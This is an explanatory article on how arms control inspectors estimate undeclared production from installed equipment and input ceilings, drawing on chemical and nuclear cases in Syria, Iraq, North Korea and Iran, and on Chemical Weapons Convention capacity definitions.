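# Estimating undeclared production from installed capacity in arms control verification

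## What a capacity estimate is and how it is calculated

A capacity estimate is a calculation of how much a facility could have produced in a given period with the equipment it has. Arms control inspectors use such estimates to check what a government or company has told them about its past production. They cannot watch a factory all year, and they often arrive long after production, when the product is gone. The equipment is usually easier to find. Inspectors use its quantity and size to calculate the most the plant could have made, then subtract what the owner declared. The result is an upper limit on undeclared production.

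Most experience with the method comes from chemical, biological and nuclear plants. There is now some interest in applying similar checks to AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how nuclear verification might apply to rules on training AI models with very large numbers of specialised chips.

### True in every item and still incomplete

Verification normally begins with a declaration, a formal statement by a state or company of its facilities, materials and activities. In *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, Göttsche and Glaser describe two jobs for inspectors: confirming the declared activities, and confirming with high confidence that there are no undeclared ones. The first job checks the declaration's correctness, meaning that what it contains is true, and the second checks its completeness, meaning that it includes everything it should. Correctness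 is easier to check because inspectors can go and look at what is listed, but they have no list of what was left out.

Inspectors in Syria verified the destruction of almost everything the country had declared, but the declaration itself was wrong. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical arms, in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), reported that all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 had since been destroyed (OPCW, 2025) and that it had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities (OPCW, 2026). But 19 of the 26 problems its staff had raised with the declaration since 2014 were still unresolved in late 2025, and they involved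 large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared.

After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors could visit places that had been closed to them. They found aerial bombs, rockets and production materials, and collected information on more than 100 further sites with possible links to the programme, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, which had led Syria to join the treaty. In June 2026 the new government corrected the declaration it had inherited. It added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions, the foreign minister said at a news conference covered by Arab News. Workers destroyed 42 of the undeclared bombs that August, and OPCW teams verified the destruction, according to Asharq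 Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, publishes separate findings on declared material and on all material. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. The EU, in a 2026 statement to the agency's board, put the number still under evaluation at 63. An ongoing evaluation does not imply that the IAEA suspects a state, since ruling out undeclared material takes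 far longer than checking declared material. The extra time is justified because nuclear safeguards once concentrated on declared facilities and, as Baker notes, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

More intensive searching would only partly solve the problem of hidden weapons and production. According to the US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons, and their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres, or less with shielding. The council thought that inspectors could verify declared stockpiles with high confidence. For hidden stocks and production, it aimed only to estimate very roughly how large they could get before anyone noticed.

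Inspectors may have the floor plan of a dual-use facility, one that can make both permitted and prohibited products, and visit it twice a year, yet still not know what it has made. For example, a fermenter used to grow baker's yeast can grow a pathogen the following week, and if staff clean it before an inspection, the inspectors will find an empty vessel in either case. Similarly, the operator of a reactor under safeguards could insert undeclared uranium, irradiate it to make plutonium and then remove it. The IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary gives this as an example of misuse. It lists detecting undeclared production at declared facilities as a separate aim from detecting the diversion of declared material and finding undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the state. Capacity estimates are most useful for detecting undeclared production at declared facilities, because they start from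 equipment that inspectors already know about.

### Capacity, production and stock

Three quantities are easy to run together here. Capacity is the most a facility could produce in a given time. Production is what it did produce. Stock is what exists today, and it follows from production only after several further steps:

stock = production + acquisitions from elsewhere − use − destruction − losses and decay

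Shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee estimated Iraq's stock of chemical agent. Its analysts put the combined capacity of Iraq's plants at 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year, assumed two years of full output since the end of the war with Iran, and arrived at a stock of 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes over the whole programme and had used most of it against Iran, though UN inspectors could not fully verify that account. The analysts' arithmetic was correct, but they treated capacity as production by assuming full output, and production as stock by assuming that Iraq still had everything it made in those two years.

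Overstating use can also make a stock look too small. In July 1998 the UN Special Commission (1999), which was charged with eliminating Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, found a document on the munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s. The document recorded the use of about 6,000 fewer chemical aerial bombs than Iraq had declared. Thousands more bombs could therefore have remained in 1991 than the inspectors had assumed, even if Iraq's production figures were accurate. The Commission considered that the document invalidated the starting point of its accounting.

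Inspectors also have to measure how much an agent has decayed. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard, a blistering agent, and argued that nobody needed to account for them because the mustard would have degraded. The Commission's inspectors recovered a dozen mustard-filled shells at a former storage site and sampled them in 1998. After seven years, the mustard was still 94 to 97 per cent pure.

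### The calculation

The basic formula has four factors:

production = number of units × output per unit per day × days available × utilisation

A unit is a piece of equipment that makes the product, such as a reactor vessel, a fermenter or a centrifuge. Utilisation is the fraction of its capacity at which the plant ran, so a plant that worked at its full rate on every available day has a utilisation of 1. Setting utilisation to 1 gives the plant's capacity over the period, and any lower value gives an estimate of production. The arithmetic is simple, but each factor raises questions, such as which definition of production capacity a treaty uses.

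Suppose a factory makes baker's yeast from molasses. It has five vessels, each of which turns out 1 tonne per batch; a batch takes three days, and the factory can run for 300 days a year. Each vessel can complete 100 batches, so the five together can make

5 × ⅓ tonne × 300 × 1 = 500 tonnes.

Those 500 tonnes are an upper limit on past production. The owner declares 320 tonnes. Judging by the equipment alone, the factory could have made up to 180 undeclared tonnes.

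Yeast also needs molasses, however, and the delivery records show that the factory received enough for only 400 tonnes. That is another ceiling, with its own evidence behind it. Every tonne takes both vessel time and molasses, so the factory cannot have made more than the scarcer of the two permits, and the spare vessel time above 400 tonnes is of no use to it. The same holds for any other necessary input, such as electricity, labour or containers. In general:

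production ≤ the lowest ceiling

hidden production ≤ the lowest ceiling − declared production

The yeast factory's hidden production can be at most 400 − 320 = 80 tonnes, whereas the vessels alone would give a limit of 180. Averaging the two ceilings would be a mistake, because the higher one adds no information, however much work went into it. Inspectors can therefore often gain more from finding one new scarce input than from measuring the vessels more precisely.

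The UN Special Commission tried this with Iraq's R-400 bombs. Iraq had produced 1,550 of them and said it had destroyed more than 1,000 without inspectors present. About 500 of those were too badly damaged to count, so the Commission asked Iraq for documents on the bombs' parachute tail sections. A complete count of the tails would give the maximum number of R-400s that Iraq could have produced. It would not show how many had held biological agents, because the tail section is the same whatever the filling.

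Enrichment capacity and uranium supply also both limit how much enriched uranium a plant can produce. An enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and its operators record both the enrichment work done and the uranium received. The National Research Council proposed comparing the recorded work with the plant's capacity, and the uranium received with the product and waste that left. In its illustration, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium yield 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so the uranium received limits the product even when the plant has spare capacity.

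The subtraction can give a negative number. If the yeast factory had declared 450 tonnes but had only enough molasses for 400, either the inspectors would have missed some molasses or the owner would have overstated production. An owner might overstate production to account for raw material that went somewhere else.

The 80-tonne limit also applies only to yeast. If the owner had used the vessels to make a different product from a different raw material, inspectors could not use the molasses to estimate how much was made. They would have to look at spare vessel time instead. The 320 tonnes of yeast take up 320 of the 500 possible batches, which leaves 180 for something else. For a dual-use plant this may well be the more relevant number, and inspectors have to decide which product they are worried about before they know which ceilings apply. They also need some assurance that the 320 declared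 batches really were yeast.

### A sixth vessel

An undeclared sixth vessel would raise the true equipment ceiling by 100 tonnes, to 600. It could also raise the amount the owner could hide by 100 tonnes, depending on the molasses supply.

| Situation | True equipment ceiling | True molasses ceiling | Most the owner could hide | What inspectors who know of five vessels would calculate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
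| Five vessels, all molasses counted | 500 t | 400 t | 80 t | 80 t |
| Six vessels, all molasses counted | 600 t | 400 t | 80 t | 80 t |
| Six vessels, secret molasses for another 100 t | 600 t | 500 t | 180 t | 80 t |
| Six vessels, no usable molasses records | 600 t | none | 280 t | 180 t |

If the inspectors have counted all the molasses, the sixth vessel does not change their estimate, because the molasses ceiling is already lower than the equipment ceiling. This is an advantage of calculating several ceilings, since a mistake in one does no harm as long as a lower one is sound. The protection fails if the owner has hidden both the vessel and some of the molasses, and an owner who conceals a vessel will presumably want something to put in it. In that case the inspectors could make no error in their calculation and still estimate 80 tonnes when the true figure could be 180.

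The rule therefore holds only for equipment and materials the inspectors know about, or for inputs they have counted across the whole country. Measurements at Syria's 27 declared facilities could not have put a limit on what its undeclared production facility made. The UN Special Commission acknowledged the same weakness in its figures for Iraq. Its accounts of Iraq's weapons balanced the totals Iraq had declared, and it warned that it had not verified all of those totals. It presented no such balance for biological weapons, including anthrax, because neither side of the balance had a firm basis.

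### Ceilings and best estimates

An estimate is a ceiling on production only if it assumes that every vessel works, every batch succeeds, and the plant takes no holidays beyond those the inspectors are sure of. Using a typical value where the most productive one is needed can make the estimate too low. For example, if a skilled crew at the yeast factory could finish a batch in two and a half days instead of three, the five vessels could make 600 tonnes a year, as much as six vessels would make at three days per batch.

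A best estimate uses the most likely value for each factor. Suppose the cleaning logs and electricity bills indicate a utilisation of about 0.66, and almost certainly between 0.60 and 0.72. The best estimate of production is then 330 tonnes, with a range of 300 to 360. Verification specialists call the difference between a calculated figure and the declared one the gap. Measured from the best estimate, the factory's gap is 10 tonnes, which is well within the uncertainty, so there is no sign that the owner lied. The gap can also correctly be measured from the ceiling, which makes it 80 tonnes.

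A ceiling on production and a best estimate of it have different uses. If a factory could have made at most 80 tonnes of yeast, and that is too little to matter, inspectors can close the file without knowing how the factory was run. A high ceiling cannot prove hidden production. It shows only that there was room for it, as there is in most factories, since few run at full capacity all year. A best estimate is a better guide to what probably happened and where inspectors should look next, but it cannot exclude hidden production because the true figure may be higher.

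The difference between a ceiling and a best estimate grows quickly because the factors multiply. Four factors that are each 10 per cent too high give a result that is 46 per cent too high (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). In a best estimate, some errors are usually high and others low, so they partly cancel, whereas a ceiling deliberately uses a high value for every factor. This is harmless as long as everyone remembers that the figure is a ceiling. Statistical tests can help to judge whether a gap is larger than measurement error would explain, but they cannot correct a comparison that treats a ceiling as a best estimate.

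### Who makes the estimates

The IAEA is the best placed of the bodies that do this work, because states with comprehensive safeguards agreements must give it design information on their nuclear facilities. The IAEA notes that, under the current rules, this duty begins as soon as a state decides to build. Inspectors can therefore know the intended capacity before the plant is built. The OPCW, which inspects chemical plants, has a harder task because the chemical industry is full of dual-use equipment. In Syria, a dedicated assessment team worked to resolve the gaps in Syria's declaration, and an Office of Special Missions has had that task since June 2025.

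The UN commissions in Iraq (the Special Commission and, from 1999, its successor, the Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission) had to reconstruct programmes that the government had spent years concealing. In its first four years, the Special Commission reached several favourable conclusions by taking Iraq's declarations at face value, which it had to revise after a senior official, Hussein Kamal, left the country in August 1995 and a large cache of documents came to light. By June 1998 it had narrowed its work to a list of priorities that centred on weapons unaccounted for, and had set aside full verification of production capacities, among other things.

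Intelligence services also estimate capacity, usually without the right to enter the plant and often for readers whose needs differ from an inspector's. The Joint Intelligence Committee produced its estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes for military commanders, who needed to know how long Iraq might keep up chemical attacks. A high figure is prudent for that purpose. An inspector who used the same figure to measure what Iraq should declare would have concluded that thousands of tonnes were missing before checking any records.

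## Counting the equipment

The first factor in the calculation is the number of units. Inspectors usually start from the owner's declaration and check it by counting the units at the plant. They can then compare the count with the sellers' records, the owner's financial accounts, satellite images, and the output of the factories that make the equipment.

All of these sources have gaps. An owner can leave equipment off a declaration, and inspectors see only the rooms they enter on the days they visit. A supplier knows what it sold, but not what the buyer got elsewhere. Accounts record payments but often don't describe the goods. Satellites photograph buildings but not the machines inside. A count of factory output misses imported machines and any that the factory made while nobody was watching.

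Inspectors also have to decide what to count as a unit. This is fairly easy at an enrichment plant, which may hold thousands of nearly identical centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes. It is harder at a chemical plant, which has many kinds of equipment, including reactors, condensers, heat exchangers, distillation columns and filling machines, and where a second condenser does not double the output. Inspectors can use a total count to detect missing equipment, but to calculate capacity they need to know the number and size of the reactors and what they are connected to.

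### Iraq's chemical equipment

Iraq declared thousands of pieces of chemical process equipment between 1991 and 1997. The Gulf War had destroyed or badly damaged almost all the plants they came from, and the Special Commission could not trace everything. It appears to have counted only about 450 major pieces it considered critical for making chemical agents. In *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), its successor, the Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), reconstructed that count from the files. Most of the equipment was corrosion-resistant, with glass, a high-nickel alloy or a similar material on every surface that touched the chemicals. Less resistant equipment would work for most of the steps in making an agent, but it would wear out quickly in some of them.

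The Special Commission located about 380 of the 450 pieces.

| Pieces (approximate) | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| 100 | Survived the war; Iraq destroyed them under supervision in 1992–94 |
| 80 | Inspectors saw them damaged and considered them unusable |
| 200 | Went to civilian plants under monitoring; Iraq destroyed them in 1997 |
| 70 | Inspectors could not identify them individually |

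The 70 unidentified pieces were less of a problem than the equipment Iraq later recovered or repaired. Inspectors saw tens of pieces under the rubble of bombed production buildings, though they could not count them exactly, and images supported Iraq's claim that the equipment had been inside. But Iraq later declared that it had dug 29 pieces out of those buildings in 1999 and 2000, when no inspectors were in the country, and stored them to protect them from thieves. It also declared that it had repaired three pieces it had earlier destroyed under supervision.

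The error over the 200 pieces in civilian plants was more serious. Iraq said it had neither bought nor used them for chemical weapons, so the Commission let civilian plants have them. In 1996 the Commission determined that the weapons programme had procured and used all 200. By Iraq's original account, the programme had owned about 250 of the 450 major pieces. The true figure was 80 per cent higher, although inspectors had found no new machines and had only corrected the history of those they had already counted. An estimate of Iraq's past production based on the 250 pieces could have set the ceiling too low.

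In 1997 Iraq told the Commission about 16 more pieces of glass equipment, built for pilot-scale work, between laboratory and factory size. The Commission established that Iraq had bought them for its chemical weapons programme and asked for an explanation. Iraq then presented another 181. (UNMOVIC gives the total as 187, but its two figures add up to 197.) The Special Commission's report of January 1999, circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), also gives 197. According to that report, Iraq removed the pieces from its main chemical weapons plant before the first inspectors arrived in 1991, and kept moving them between sites around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996.

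The glass equipment was small and unused, so it would have added nothing to an estimate of past production and little to one of future capacity. But inspectors had worked in Iraq for six years without finding it, and it filled only two of 20 containers. The Commission lost confidence in Iraq's accounting and made the completeness of the equipment declarations a priority. Iraq explained the containers' movements in July 1998, but inspectors had not finished checking the explanation on site when they left that December.

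### The same machines in ordinary factories

Even a complete count of the weapons programme's equipment would have left out much of what Iraq could have used. UNMOVIC noted that civilian plants had several hundred major pieces of corrosion-resistant equipment, bought for legitimate purposes but of the same types as those in the weapons programme. In theory, Iraq could have assembled a chemical weapons plant from this equipment if it also had the chemical precursors.

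Inspectors estimating past production count the equipment that the programme used. If they are estimating future production, they have to include all the equipment it could use, which in an industrial country may be a very large number of pieces. Adding up every suitable vessel in Iraq would have given a ceiling that was unlikely to be too low but was too high to be much help. None of the production units that UNMOVIC had inspected by March 2003 could make agents or their key precursors as they were then set up.

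Iraq could also make new equipment, and inspectors had a better way to set an upper limit on their estimate of how much. Its workshops could turn corrosion-resistant metal sheet into most of the equipment a plant needs, but Iraq could not make the sheet or line ordinary steel with glass or plastic. It had to import the sheet, and those imports had to be reported, so inspectors could count the sheet to estimate the maximum number of new corrosion-resistant machines. In 2002 Iraq declared that it had made some of its stored sheet into equipment, which UNMOVIC placed under monitoring. This method did not work for machines of plain stainless or carbon steel, since Iraq could build those itself and did not have to report imports of the metal.

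### Suppliers' records and unpaid goods

The best results in Iraq came where a supplier cooperated. Iraq declared that it had imported 819 long-range missiles, and the country that sold them gave the Commission its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other components. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 85 of the missiles in 1991. Inspectors excavated the remains and identified engines from 83 of them. The United Nations letter records that by November 1997 the Commission's members were satisfied that 817 of the 819 missiles were accounted for. Serial numbers would work just as well for production equipment, such as reactors or centrifuges, as they did for these weapons.

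The supplier could not help with anything Iraq had made itself. The same list of destroyed missiles included seven that Iraq had built, and inspectors never found their remains. The import total was also correct only if Iraq had no second seller. The Commission had heard reports of other sources but had no evidence to confirm them.

Information from foreign suppliers led inspectors to 18 major pieces of chemical equipment that the weapons organisation had bought on behalf of others. The inspectors placed this equipment under monitoring after Iraq had shown that it was not meant for weapons. But the suppliers did not provide enough information to verify the last contracts, with deliveries in 1988 and 1989.

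After Hussein Kamal's departure, Iraq handed over papers that included a statement of its chemical weapons organisation's accounts. At the end of 1988, the organisation had a credit balance of 738,145 Iraqi dinars, then about $2.2 million, with 15 foreign companies, some of which had sold it process equipment. UNMOVIC thought the companies might have delivered more equipment before the Gulf War, and asked Iraq for evidence of what had happened to the money.

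The $2.2 million is difficult to convert into a number of machines because it could have paid for reactors, spare parts or chemicals, or the companies could have returned it. UNMOVIC did not try to estimate how much equipment was missing. It also thought the balance mattered less because Iraq already had several hundred suitable pieces in civilian plants, so a few more would have added little to the country's capability.

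### Sizing the hall at Yongbyon

In North Korea there was no inspection programme to build on, and outsiders learned most of what they knew about its enrichment equipment from one visit. In November 2010 officials showed a group from Stanford University a centrifuge hall in a former fuel rod plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Siegfried Hecker, a nuclear scientist in the group, estimated that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, which are groups of centrifuges connected by pipes. The North Koreans put its capacity at 8,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. The SWU measures the effort needed to enrich uranium, and converting it into kilograms of enriched uranium takes further assumptions.

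By August 2013, overhead images showed that the hall had doubled in size. If the new half held the same centrifuges at the same spacing, the whole hall would have held about 4,000. The images could not confirm this, since the extension might have been empty or held more powerful machines. Hecker had also considered whether the centrifuges he saw were a mock-up, and put the probability below 5 per cent. He later lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most, because North Korea was doing so much construction around the building.

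Neither the visit nor the images could rule out a second hall elsewhere. In *A Bayesian Model to Assess the Size of North Korea's Uranium Enrichment*, Bistline, Blum and colleagues (2015), including Hecker, therefore estimated how many centrifuges North Korea could have built from the parts and materials it was likely to have. They did not use the size of the hall as an input to their model, and they compared the results with the 8,000 SWU figure.

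The analysis began with a list of 30 components, materials and machines needed to make centrifuges. Two experts removed everything North Korea could probably get in unlimited amounts, including uranium. Seven items remained: high-strength aluminium, two grades of maraging steel (a very strong alloy used for rotors), pivot bearings, ring magnets, special oils and electronic controllers.

The next step was to estimate the stock of each item. North Korea could make an item at home, in which case the model treated the supply as unlimited, or import it from Europe and Japan, Russia, China, Iran or Pakistan. Hecker and a colleague, Chaim Braun, gave a low and a high figure for imports from each source, with a 10 per cent chance that the true amount was below the low figure and the same chance that it was above the high one. The figures for pivot bearings from Russia were 1,000 and 10,000. The model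 fitted a probability curve to each pair and combined the curves in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update when new evidence arrives. For example, if an intelligence service detected four shipments of aluminium from China by sea, the expected amount of Chinese aluminium in North Korea would rise by 400 tonnes.

A computer then drew a random stock of every item from these distributions and worked out the best use of it:

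maximise the sum of (capacity per centrifuge × number built), over all designs

subject to, for every part: amount used ≤ amount in stock

The centrifuge designs were Pakistani. The older P-1 has an aluminium rotor, while the more powerful P-2 has a steel one. Each P-2 needs 6 kilograms of maraging steel and one pivot bearing. Suppose the computer randomly draws 6 tonnes of finished steel and 3,000 bearings. A programme that built only P-2s could make 1,000 before running out of steel, with 2,000 bearings left over. Repeating the draw 10,000 times gave a probability distribution for North Korea's total enrichment capacity.

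The median capacity was 35,400 SWU a year, more than four times the 8,000 SWU North Korea had claimed for the hall. Capacity exceeded that claim in 81 per cent of the runs and was close to zero in 14 per cent. Pivot bearings most often limited capacity, doing so in 36 per cent of runs. If North Korea could make its own bearings, the median would rise to 43,300 SWU, and with unlimited supplies of every item it would exceed 170,000 SWU.

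These figures are closer to possible upper limits than to a count of machines. The model assumed that North Korea would build the best combination its parts allowed, and it included centrifuges in reserve and any that could be running within a year. A doubled hall with twice the claimed capacity would account for 16,000 SWU, less than half the median. The rest could have been in another plant or in storage as spare machines or parts, or it might not have existed if the experts had overestimated the imports.

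The results also depend heavily on a few judgments. The 14 per cent chance of almost no capacity comes from two of them, a 0.9 probability that North Korea could obtain ring magnets and a 0.95 probability that it could obtain the oils (0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86). Hecker, who had been in the hall, thought such an outcome much less likely. Bistline and colleagues first assumed that each country's exports were independent of the others'. When they assumed instead that countries were more likely to ignore export controls if others did, the median rose to 52,200 SWU. They called their numbers illustrative. Their more lasting result may be the list of bottlenecks, which shows which imports an intelligence service should watch.

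### How the IAEA lost count of Iran's centrifuges

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries, the IAEA continuously monitored the equipment that Iran used to make rotor tubes, the spinning part of a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of some rotors. This gave inspectors better information than estimates of parts. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so if inspectors know how many rotors a country started with, how many it has made since, and that it has imported none, they can calculate the maximum number of centrifuges it could have, wherever it keeps them. Counting rotors at the factory therefore also puts an upper limit on the size of any secret plant, which counting centrifuges at declared plants cannot do.

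Iran began to abandon its commitments under the agreement in May 2019, after the United States had withdrawn, and stopped implementing them on 23 February 2021. Inspectors lost access to the workshops where it made, assembled and tested centrifuges. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the agreement. As a result, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, an unbroken record of how many Iran had made and where they were. The agency does not expect to restore it. Returning inspectors could count the machines Iran showed them but would have no record of any others made during the gap.

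For the next four years, inspectors continued to visit Iran's declared enrichment plants, so the IAEA had a good count of the centrifuges installed there, but it had no count of the centrifuges Iran had made. Just before Israel attacked in June 2025, the three plants contained 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges, and nobody outside Iran knew how many more were in storage.

The attacks, which the United States joined, lasted from 13 to 24 June. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concluded that they had destroyed or disabled every installed centrifuge, almost 22,000 in all. The IAEA assessed from satellite images that the attacks had also hit a centre in Tehran that made and tested advanced rotors, destroyed two buildings at a component workshop in Karaj and struck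 another workshop at Isfahan. Iran may still have had centrifuges, because the 22,000 included only installed machines. The number in storage was unknown both before and after the attacks.

The agency was better able to estimate Iran's enriched uranium than its centrifuge production, at least up to the day of the first attack. From Iran's reports, its own recent inspections and the past performance of the plants, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. It could estimate production in the last few weeks because it knew which cascades had been running. For centrifuges, it would have had to estimate more than four years of production without records from the workshops.

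The IAEA's knowledge has not improved since. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, states that the agency cannot provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges or on whether Iran has stopped making them. The United States and Israel had attacked again from 28 February, and in that reporting period inspectors could visit only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which does not enrich uranium, so a visit there adds nothing to the centrifuge count. The next report, in September, recorded no access to any nuclear facility, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Inspectors returned to Bushehr that month but not to other key sites, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful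 activity*.

Iran has also declared an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA that it intended to set up the new plant at Isfahan and that the design information was ready for examination there. The agency planned to go the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan. If Iran had still been following the IAEA's rule on early design information, the agency might have known the planned number of centrifuges well before the attacks. Iran stopped applying that rule in February 2021, the same day it ended its other commitments.

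### Plants that nobody has declared

Unlike the Isfahan plant, an undeclared plant is not on any list, and how likely outsiders are to find one depends heavily on what it makes. The National Research Council compared plants that could each produce enough material for about ten first nuclear weapons a year. A reactor making plutonium at that rate would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites would detect it. A centrifuge plant would need around 10,000 machines, but they would fit into about 10,000 square metres and use only some 300 kilowatts of electricity, similar to many large commercial buildings.

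Air sampling has the same bias. The council described a 1999 study, done for the IAEA, of a network of 26 sampling stations in part of the Middle East. The stations would probably have detected a small plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel in 85 per cent of the places where a state was most likely to build one. The figure for a centrifuge plant was 2 per cent, because such a plant might release a gram of enriched uranium a year or less. Wiping surfaces for particles works much better, but inspectors first have to know which building to enter.

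People are a more promising source. The council thought that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred workers for a secret weapons programme, any one of whom might talk. In 2005 it also judged that US intelligence had learned of every known foreign nuclear weapons programme relatively early. However, finding a plant is easier than estimating its capacity. China's first nuclear test used uranium from its enrichment plant at Lanzhou. American analysts had identified the plant two years before the test, but they underestimated its capacity and thought it was still three years from operating.

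A capacity estimate covers only the equipment counted, so it needs to include the places and date of the count. The last count for Iran covers three plants in May and June 2025. It leaves out the plant at Isfahan and any centrifuges Iran has made since February 2021 but not installed where inspectors could see them.

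## Converting equipment into a maximum rate of output

Once inspectors know what equipment a plant has, they need to know how much each piece can make in a day or a year. They can measure this rate in a test, calculate it from the design, or estimate it from records of similar equipment. The three methods can give rates that differ by a factor of three for the same machine, so an estimate of capacity has to include the source of its rate.

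### The treaty definition of production capacity

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines production capacity as the "annual quantitative potential for manufacturing a specific chemical" by the process a plant actually uses or, if that process is not yet running, the one its owner plans to use. This is normally the nameplate capacity, which is the output the plant has demonstrated in one or more test runs under conditions chosen to maximize output. If there is no nameplate figure, the owner uses the design capacity, which is the same output calculated from theory.

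The test conditions matter because a factory normally runs to keep costs low or purity high, so its everyday output can be well below what it could make if quantity were the only aim. The definition is less clear about how to scale a test run, which may last only a few days, up to a full year. A plant that makes 1 tonne a day in a test has an annual capacity of 365 tonnes if it never stops, but 300 tonnes if it needs 65 days a year for cleaning and repairs.

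Capacity also determines which facilities count as chemical weapons plants. The treaty exempts any facility whose capacity to synthesise certain chemicals is below 1 tonne a year. The relevant chemicals are those in Schedule 1 (the treaty's list of agents and their closest precursors) and any others that could serve as weapons and have no permitted use above 1 tonne a year. Running a large plant slowly does not exempt it, because the test is what the plant could make. But the limit applies to each facility, so several small ones could together exceed a tonne a year while each stayed exempt. Making weapons in them would still be illegal, but the owner would not have to declare and destroy them as weapons plants.

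Civilian plants that make Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial uses but could also contribute to weapons, must declare their capacity too. The form in OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) has a space for each chemical's capacity and a box to show whether the figure is nameplate or design capacity. A plant that only processes or consumes such a chemical does not have to fill in the form, even if its reactors are as large as a producer's.

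The treaty's third use of capacity was to set the pace for destroying old weapons plants. Original member states had to reduce their capacity to 60 per cent of the initial level by April 2002, 20 per cent by April 2005 and zero by April 2007. To measure partial destruction, the inspectorate used the fixed weights in OPCW's *Calculation of Residual Production Capacity of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities* (2001). Specialised equipment accounted for 75 per cent of a plant's capacity, and buildings and standard equipment for the rest. In a plant that made agents but did not fill munitions, the main production train, including the reactors, accounted for 70 per cent of the specialised equipment's share, or 52.5 per cent of the total. A plant that had lost its whole production train and nothing else would therefore still have been counted at 47.5 per cent of its capacity, although it could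 no longer make anything. These percentages are reasonable for tracking demolition, but inspectors could not use them as an upper limit on production.

When a state did not declare a weapons plant's capacity, or did not make it clear, the inspectorate estimated it from process diagrams or, if there were none, from the type of process, and consulted the state about the result. This is much closer to what inspectors do when they suspect an owner of hiding production.

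### Plants that can switch products

The treaty definition of capacity suits a plant that makes one chemical all year, but it gives a poor ceiling for a plant that can switch products because it covers only the process in use or planned. Suppose a factory makes a pesticide in reactors that could also make a nerve agent precursor. Under the treaty, the factory has a capacity for the pesticide but none for the precursor, unless the owner makes or plans to make it. Inspectors can therefore have a correct declaration and still not know how much of the precursor the reactors could produce.

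The handbook deals with part of the problem. For a multipurpose plant, owners calculate the capacity for each Schedule 2 chemical as if the plant made nothing else for a year. These capacities cannot be added together. If a plant could make 300 tonnes of chemical A or 200 tonnes of chemical B with the same equipment, its possible output in a year is any combination that satisfies

(tonnes of A ÷ 300) + (tonnes of B ÷ 200) ≤ 1

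As with the yeast factory's spare batches, making 150 tonnes of A would leave half the year free, enough time to make up to 100 tonnes of B. Inspectors can do the same calculation for an undeclared chemical, but no declaration will include its production rate, so they have to work it out from the equipment.

The words "actually used" cause a second difficulty, even for a plant with a single product. An owner who found a faster process could raise output without buying equipment. The declared capacity would be too low until the owner reported the change, and an owner hiding production would have no reason to report it.

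### Batch plants

Many chemical and most biological plants work in batches. The general formula for one vessel is

output per day = working volume × yield per volume ÷ cycle time

The working volume is the part of the vessel that the operator fills. The yield is the amount of product in each cubic metre at the end of a batch. The cycle time runs from the start of one batch to the start of the next, so it includes filling, emptying and cleaning.

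The yeast factory's vessels each made 1 tonne every three days. That would be the result if each vessel held 25 cubic metres, workers filled it to 80 per cent, and each cubic metre gave 50 kilograms of yeast:

20 × 50 ÷ 3 = 333 kilograms a day.

| Term | What inspectors can measure | What they usually have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Working volume | The vessel's total volume, from its dimensions or drawings | How full the operator dared to fill it |
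| Yield per volume | The yield of a batch they watch or sample | The best yield the staff ever achieved |
| Cycle time | Filling and emptying times, from the pumps and pipes | The shortest time for the reaction or growth, and for cleaning |

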